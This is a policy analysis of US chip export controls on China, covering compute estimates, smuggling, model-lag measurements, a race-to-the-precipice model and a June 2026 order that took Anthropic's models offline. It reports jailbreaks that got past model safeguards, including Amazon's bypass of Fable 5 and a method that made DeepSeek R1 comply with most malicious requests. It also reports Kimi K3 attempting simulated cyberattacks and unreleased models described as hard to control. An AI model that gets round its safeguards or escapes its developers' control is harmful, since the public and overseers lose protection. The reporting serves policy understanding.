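Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million. This puts Huawei's share at 3.8 percent, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range.

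In practice Huawei is probably even further behind, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's output also depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that is running out. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

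Controls on chipmaking explain much of this weakness. Without EUV machines, SMIC cannot print circuits as fine as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Miller thinks that if SMIC had been free to buy the machines from 2019, it would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

Epoch AI's figure covers only two companies, though. A comparison of the two countries would also have to include other Chinese chip designers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms already own, smuggle or rent. *Where Are They Now*, an article in a newsletter on China, reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. Both figures can be right, since Chinese designers may supply a growing share of a market that the controls keep small.

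#### The chips that Beijing kept out

Part of the shortage is China's own choice. Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Beijing told domestic firms not to buy it unless necessary. In July 2026 the US official in charge of export controls called the number shipped so far "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

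By November, however, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive did not say why the company had stopped shipments or whether the halt was permanent. The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the combined processing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year.

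McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in 2025 that China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing has since restricted a much better chip, which makes it more likely that it is instead willing to accept a shortage now to protect demand for Chinese chips.

#### Smuggling

Huawei used a shell company to obtain chips from TSMC illegally. Miller puts the number at more than 2 million. For 2023 and 2024, McGuire counts nearly 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip. He suspects that TSMC made most or all of Huawei's best chips of 2025.

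Smugglers also bring finished Nvidia chips into China. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 (McGuire, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, CFR, 2026). In its report on V4, DeepSeek does not say which chips it used.

Smuggling could supply one laboratory with enough chips to train a frontier model while barely changing China's total compute. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. But training a frontier model takes only tens of thousands of chips, while Nvidia sells millions each year.

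#### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in other countries but not buy them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

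The rule that took effect on 19 November targets this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered or have a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, either in one data centre or in several that work together. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 758 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

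It is too early to see any effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese customer that uses a foreign front company might still get access.

### How far Chinese models trail

Several organisations have measured the gap in months, including Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder, a news site, reports a further estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

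| Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter test |
| UK AISI | Open models and the frontier, in an analysis from before July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 |
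| CAISI | The same models, on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 |

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, its researchers measured how long it had been since an American model first outscored the best Chinese model available that day. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

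The open-weight figure is a useful guide to how far China lags because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the figure depends on how catching up is defined. The lag is four months if an open model counts as level when it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled results, and six months if it must have the higher score outright.

#### One model, three answers

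Estimates put DeepSeek V4 about two, three to six, or eight months behind the leading US models. They differ mostly because they use different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics exam, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 90 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 96 percent. Both tests are too easy for current models to reveal much of a gap.

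The gap was wide on harder tests. V4 scored 46 percent against 79 on abstract reasoning problems, 44 against 78 on rewriting software in another programming language, and 32 against 71 on cybersecurity challenges. Developers cannot look up the questions in the first two tests, so they cannot easily train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models generally do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers focus more on public ones.

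CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of eight months is therefore better than the estimate of two months based on DeepSeek's tests.

#### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which appeared to have closed the gap with American models. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web interfaces in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Arena also ranked it above Anthropic's previous flagship for text.

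A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at carrying out cyberattacks, which matters more for catastrophic risk than skill at designing web pages. The evaluators asked the models to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

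That gap may have shrunk quickly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent. By early December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). American models have also improved since July, so the new score cannot be converted directly into a gap in months.

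All these comparisons cover only released models. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, as their employees told Mills, so the gap between the two countries' best models is probably larger than the published figures. For released models, four to eight months is a reasonable estimate. UK AISI's figures suggest that the gap has been narrowing since the start of 2025, when the institute put open models six to ten months behind.

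### What would the lag have been without controls?

A short lag does not show that the controls had little effect, because Chinese developers might have drawn level or taken the lead without them. Miller makes this kind of comparison for chipmaking, asking what SMIC would have produced with EUV machines, but for AI models he mostly compares China with the United States. He finds a small gap and concludes that the controls have not seriously slowed improvements in quality. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Chinese developers have kept fairly close despite the controls.

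If compute alone determined a model's ability, Chinese developers would trail American ones by roughly 16 months, at least twice the lag that most of the measurements show. McGuire reports that the compute in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. Assuming that Chinese developers also have one-seventh of the compute, the lag would be ln 7 / ln 4.2, or about 1.4 years.

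By the same calculation, a developer four to eight months behind the leader would have 38 to 62 percent of the leader's compute. Chinese developers are therefore doing better than their chips would suggest. They may concentrate their chips on a few training runs, use them more efficiently, or learn from American models.

Chinese AI companies would have had many more chips without the controls. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If China could buy the same share of the compute Nvidia will sell in 2026, it would get 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, at least five times Huawei's output. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* says it is possible, perhaps likely, that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China without the controls.

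The timing complicates this argument. The lag was longest in May 2024, only seven months after the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers legally buy A800 and H800 chips for a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The early lag therefore probably had more to do with a late start than with the controls. The lag then shrank while the controls tightened, but if Chinese developers started late and were catching up, it would have shrunk with or without controls.

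The controls have had a clearer effect on how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model in 2025, and in April 2026 it acknowledged that a shortage of chips kept it from serving V4 Pro to most customers. A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem. However, Miller cites media reports that up to 80 percent of the AI chips in China may be idle, partly because state-owned firms run their data centres badly. Those chips may be the wrong kind or in the wrong place to help DeepSeek.

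The controls have probably made Chinese models somewhat weaker and much harder to offer at scale. Nobody has reliably estimated how many months the controls have set back the models' capabilities.

### Two readings of the same record

McGuire, writing for CFR, sees DeepSeek V4 as evidence that the controls work. He points out that V4 trails the best American models, is available to few customers, and allegedly depended on smuggled American chips and on copying American models. He credits the controls with helping the United States gain a lead of about seven months, and thinks closing the loopholes could extend it to years.

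Graylin and Rosenwasser reach the opposite conclusion, that three years of tightening restrictions failed to open a lasting gap and that the gap narrowed instead. They argue that the restrictions may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology and then give it away. They also point to OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

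Neither side shows what would have happened without the controls. OpenRouter traffic reflects price as well as quality, so cheap models can win customers without being at the frontier. Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that the gap has narrowed since 2024, but self-sufficiency explains this poorly. Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips when they can get them, and Huawei makes too few chips to have driven the progress.

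Their argument may hold up better in the long run. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers who have to use Huawei chips find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more useful. The process is at an early stage, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

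If DeepSeek did train V4 on banned chips, the controls failed to stop the project McGuire cites as evidence that they work. The smuggling suggests that Chinese laboratories badly want American chips, so tighter controls might slow them down. But the lead of several years that he describes depends on enforcement that the United States has not achieved so far.

### Money, people and copying

Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even if they could buy any chip. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that the largest American cloud companies will spend roughly $725 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings attributes the shortage of compute in Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls.

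The two causes are hard to separate, since a company that cannot buy chips has less reason to build data centres. McGuire thinks this is the main reason Chinese spending is low. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chips. But DeepSeek grew out of a wealthy hedge fund, and money may be a problem for start-ups that depend on outside investors.

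The United States also has an advantage in talent. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. This would help American laboratories and deprive other countries of talent even without chip controls. But it does not easily explain why the gap has changed since 2024, and McGuire believes China already equals or surpasses the United States in research talent.

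Copying, by contrast, shortens the lag. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. CFR reports that the White House and the leading American laboratories have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale.

Distillation could also help explain why Chinese models do well on some tests and badly on others. The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. A distilled model may pick up what the stronger model often shows its users, such as good web design, but miss abilities that the stronger model's safeguards block.

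Chip controls do little against distillation, because collecting a model's answers takes far less compute than developing the abilities behind them. Copying is also one reason a follower slows down when the leader pauses.

### The developers the controls leave out

Even effective chip controls on China do not restrict American developers, who have so far reached new capabilities first. In the leader-and-follower model, the controls delay only the follower, so they do not change when a dangerous capability first appears.

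Export controls can delay the day when anyone can download a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters within days of that assessment. If the controls had delayed K3 by another six months, defenders would have had that much longer to fix their systems before every criminal group could run such a model.

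That benefit is limited to misuse, and it lasts only while no American or European developer has published an equally capable open-weight model. Export controls do not reduce the risk from the unreleased models that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described to Mills as difficult or impossible to control, because those models belong to American companies, which can buy as many advanced chips as they can afford.

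## Do export controls buy time for caution or speed up the race?

A longer American lead lowers catastrophic risk only if someone uses the extra months to make AI safer, and so far there is little sign of that. American companies have used part of their lead to prepare defenders for dangerous models, but they have barely slowed down, and the US government has not forced them to. Export controls may also make China more hostile and less dependent on American technology, which would cancel some of the benefit.

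### The case for a longer lead

Supporters of the controls argue first that fewer developers will have dangerous capabilities, and that the most careless developers will get them later. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument with figures on Chinese laboratories. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on whether their models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it gains commercially from controls on them.

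A leader that is well ahead can also be careful without losing its lead. Anthropic expects that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate. It thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A large advantage in compute might even let American developers be cautious without halting development. If Chinese developers have one-seventh as much compute, the Americans could match them on new capabilities and still have six-sevenths of their own compute left for safety research and serving customers.

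Finally, the United States could use chips to bargain, offering them in return for Chinese safety commitments and withholding them if China broke its word. But keeping a lead requires keeping chips from China, so a government cannot get the full benefit of both the lead and the trade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips may not remain a chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and better algorithms reduce the need for hardware. It also argues that Washington's changes of policy leave allies unable to plan. Those changes must make Beijing wary too, since the next administration, or the same one a few months later, may break a promise of chips.

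### The case against

A week after the first controls, poppinfresh (2022) posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and asked how the rules would affect the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught Chinese undergraduates online, replied that China would take the rules as a sign that the United States saw itself in an AI arms race. He thought the controls would encourage China to put more money and talent into AI. But Chinese leaders already had reasons to invest. As Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls.

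Another commenter, aogara, worried that the United States would lose leverage, because a China that makes its own chips does not have to accept safety standards to get American ones. By November 2026 there was some evidence for this. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. Chinese laboratories still smuggle and rent American chips, so the United States has lost more leverage over the Chinese government than over Chinese developers.

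Claims that China is self-sufficient in chips need checking. In 2022, the commenter aogara cited CodeGeeX, a language model trained entirely on Huawei chips, as an example of Chinese independence. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that TSMC had made those chips in Taiwan and could no longer do so.

The controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can still win users by letting them run the model on their own hardware. This would undo much of the first benefit, because one open-weight release gives the capability to everyone. But chip shortages are only one possible motive, and Chinese companies have not all responded the same way. In May 2026 Anthropic saw them starting to keep their best models private, but Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights that November.

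#### War over Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy those chips freely, a war that stopped TSMC's factories would have cut off China's supply as well as America's. Export controls reduce what China would lose in such a war, which may weaken one reason for it not to attack Taiwan.

poppinfresh found this plausible but called the evidence that economic ties promote peace "surprisingly mixed". There is also an argument in the other direction. If war is most likely when a rising power overtakes an established one, controls that postpone that moment could keep the peace for longer. poppinfresh could not tell which effect was larger. The controls cover only advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and a war would cost China far more trade than that, so their effect on a decision to invade is probably small. Even a small effect matters when both countries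 have nuclear weapons. For AI development itself, losing TSMC would be a severe setback in the United States too.

#### A joint pause

Critics argue that a longer American lead makes it harder for the United States and China to agree on a pause. Chinese leaders are unlikely to sign a deal that keeps their country in second place. A deal that set the same ceiling for both countries would require the United States to wait while China caught up, and American politicians would have to give up more if the lead were longer.

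Anthropic expects the opposite, that safety talks will go best when the United States is far ahead. This is plausible for agreements in which China wants something Americans have, such as better ways of testing models. It is much less plausible for a cap on AI capabilities, because the United States would have to give up its lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a lead affects caution when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

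Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the rival. Hostility ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it a success worth about s − Δ on average. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, and this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Cutting corners pays when

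s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The teams keep undercutting each other on safety until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e, at which point the follower gains nothing by cutting its own safety further. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can take full precautions.

With hostility at 1 and a small lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A large lead of 0.8 reduces the chance to 20 percent. Lower hostility helps as well:

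| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, hostility 0.5 | Chance of disaster, hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

The leader's caution depends on the lead divided by hostility, so export controls reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than hostility. If they double both the lead, from 0.1 to 0.2, and hostility, from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 80 percent. If hostility doubles but the lead grows only to 0.15, the chance rises to 85 percent. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

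Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues model two teams, each with a random capability between 0 and 1. With hostility set at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent if both capabilities are public, but 50 percent if neither team knows even its own. A leader that can see a rival close behind drops most of its precautions, while a team that knows nothing takes moderate ones. With hostility at 0.5, the figures are 42 percent and zero. Chip controls do little to hide either country's progress, since testers compare the two countries' released models month by month. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

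### Where the model fits badly

In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. If the two leading teams are both American, controls on China do not change the lead that determines the winner's caution. Controls can still remove a competitor, but when capabilities are public and hostility is 1, going from six teams to five lowers the average chance of disaster only from 86 to 83 percent.

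The controls matter more if American companies mind losing to China much more than losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same hostility, but their reasoning also works when hostility varies. Suppose the leading company is 0.05 ahead of an American rival with a hostility of 0.1, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese rival with a hostility of 1. Competition with the American rival alone would leave the leader's safety at 0.5, but competition with the Chinese rival lowers it to 0.2. Controls that double the lead over the Chinese rival raise the leader's safety to 0.4. Once that lead passes 0.5, tighter controls don't raise safety any further, because competition with the American rival now sets the limit.

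A national lead is hard to use for caution. An American company that pauses for six months may still be ahead of China but will probably fall behind its competitors at home. The government would have to restrain all the American companies together, or they would have to agree among themselves to hold back.

In the model, the race also ends when one team succeeds, and every team knows how much risk it is taking. Real developers may underestimate the danger and skip precautions even with a comfortable lead. Like the leader-and-follower model, this one leaves out theft and the spread of a capability to many groups.

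### Does the answer depend on superintelligence?

Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser when the government introduced the controls. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs that January, argue that the right policy depends on three uncertain facts. The first is whether AI will progress to superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or level off for a long time. They also ask whether breakthroughs are hard to copy and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. For the four in which China is racing, they recommend different controls:

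| Superintelligence within reach? | Hard to catch up? | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce |
| Yes | No | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| No | Yes | Keep them to slow China, without hindering the spread of American AI abroad |
| No | No | Little benefit, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |

In the first of these worlds, Sullivan and Feldman also suggest that the two countries might agree to limit development while safety work catches up. They expect this deal to be fragile because each side would distrust the other, struggle to verify compliance and gain a lot by cheating. They therefore recommend the tightest controls in the same world where a joint pause would be most valuable, even though the controls might make the pause harder to negotiate. If China were not racing, the United States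 could more comfortably slow down alone, but Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used this framework to defend sales of the H200. It argued that scaling had "hit a wall" and that models had become commodities, so strict controls would mainly cause American firms to lose the world's largest chip market.

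The premise that progress had stalled was soon out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. By November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were telling Mills about far stronger unreleased models that they struggled to contain.

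Faster progress weakens the case for selling chips but does not prove that the strictest controls are right. Brookings also argued that the controls had limited effect because Chinese firms had built highly capable models anyway, and that argument does not depend on AI progress reaching a plateau. Chinese developers trail by only four to eight months and can copy American models by distillation, so catching up looks fairly easy, but China's own chips are still scarce. Sullivan and Feldman describe several possible worlds, and the present looks most like the one in which controls can buy some time but cannot secure a lasting lead.

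### Has anyone used the lead for safety?

The limited release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic could give defenders a head start because no one had published an equally capable model. If a Chinese developer had published one that April, criminals would have had these abilities at the same time as the Firefox team. Export controls may have contributed to that head start, though nobody knows how much.

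This helped against misuse by outsiders. But it did not mean that Anthropic trained its next model more slowly, and loss of control could begin inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security, but did not say that its lead over China had made the delay possible.

American officials have mostly tried to protect the lead. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, AsiaOne reports. In September both Trump and Xi rejected calls from within the US technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). If a government always tries to extend its lead, it never uses that lead to be more cautious. So far the lead has given defenders some months to guard against misuse, but it has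 done little to reduce the risk that developers lose control of their own systems.

### Chips in the talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has bargained with chips, but apparently not for safety commitments. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan (2026). Brookings reports that, alongside a 25 percent tariff, sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, and sellers had to check their customers to prevent military use. None of these terms required Chinese developers to test their models or keep the parameters private.

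Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Before they met in Washington that September, one open question was how to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack (The Straits Times, *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. Such a channel could stop a misunderstanding from escalating, but it does not limit what either country builds.

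On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips and remote access. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Tighter controls therefore did not prevent a modest agreement that required both sides to give up little. Both would have to give up a great deal for a pause, and neither leader has shown interest in one, so export controls are not the main obstacle to it at present. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

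### What people predicted in 2022

Four years later, it is possible to check some of the predictions in the EA Forum discussion, most of which came from the comments.

| Prediction in October 2022 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The controls will slow Chinese AI by a few years (aogara) | Released Chinese models trail by four to eight months, and nobody knows how far they would trail without controls |
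| The United States will lose leverage over Chinese AI (aogara) | Partly right: Beijing discourages purchases of the H200, but Chinese laboratories still seek American chips |
| China will invest more in AI (Miller) | China makes a growing share of its own AI chips, but its push began before the controls |
| Cooperation on other global dangers will suffer (aogara) | The two countries have made small agreements on AI itself, which says little about pandemics or climate |
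| War will become more likely (aogara) | The two countries are not at war, but four years of peace is weak evidence about a rare event |

poppinfresh made few firm predictions and wondered whether the delay to Chinese AI would come to years or decades. Measured by the gap between released models, it has been much shorter than that.

The commenters also disagreed about which government would be more careful. aogara wrote that China "more or less does not care" about extinction risks from AI, and ofer asked for evidence that China cared less than the US government. At the September 2026 summit, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests than American ones. The argument for an American lead is therefore stronger when it rests on how companies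 behave today than when it rests on which government would restrain them.

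## Can national security powers stop a dangerous model?

National security powers can take a dangerous model away from the public within hours, which no American safety law can do. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. But the department used an export law, so its order depended on users' nationality and did not bar Anthropic from training a stronger model. Other national security powers address less of the danger, and the Pentagon has used one of them against a developer that wanted limits on military use.

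### The June order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

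Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's order to a call on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding while talking to White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

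The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. It did not demand a shutdown, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A company that already checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it went offline.

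### Why the government acted

The reason given in the letter was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

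Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

Trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any ties. Herrera and Nolan add that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5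 came out.

The motives for using these powers were therefore mixed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global (2026)). He said that the department's CAISI does this kind of assessment. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have decided that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities, but at the time they published nothing that would let others check.

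### How dangerous was the weakness?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, the order took almost no capability away from attackers.

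Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. Officials can restrict it only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not, or whenever it has a sensitive ability, even if other tools have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach, which requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to administer but could cover almost any frontier model.

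The government's better argument is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from an American nonprofit, points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, the public version would be dangerous too, but the Amazon finding did not show that they could. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, although Anthropic expected that somebody eventually might. An emergency shutdown would make sense for a universal jailbreak, but it is hard to justify for one that gives attackers only what they can already get from Kimi K2.7.

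### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department regularly uses is-informed letters in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular foreign customers and often come before a public rule. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was new.

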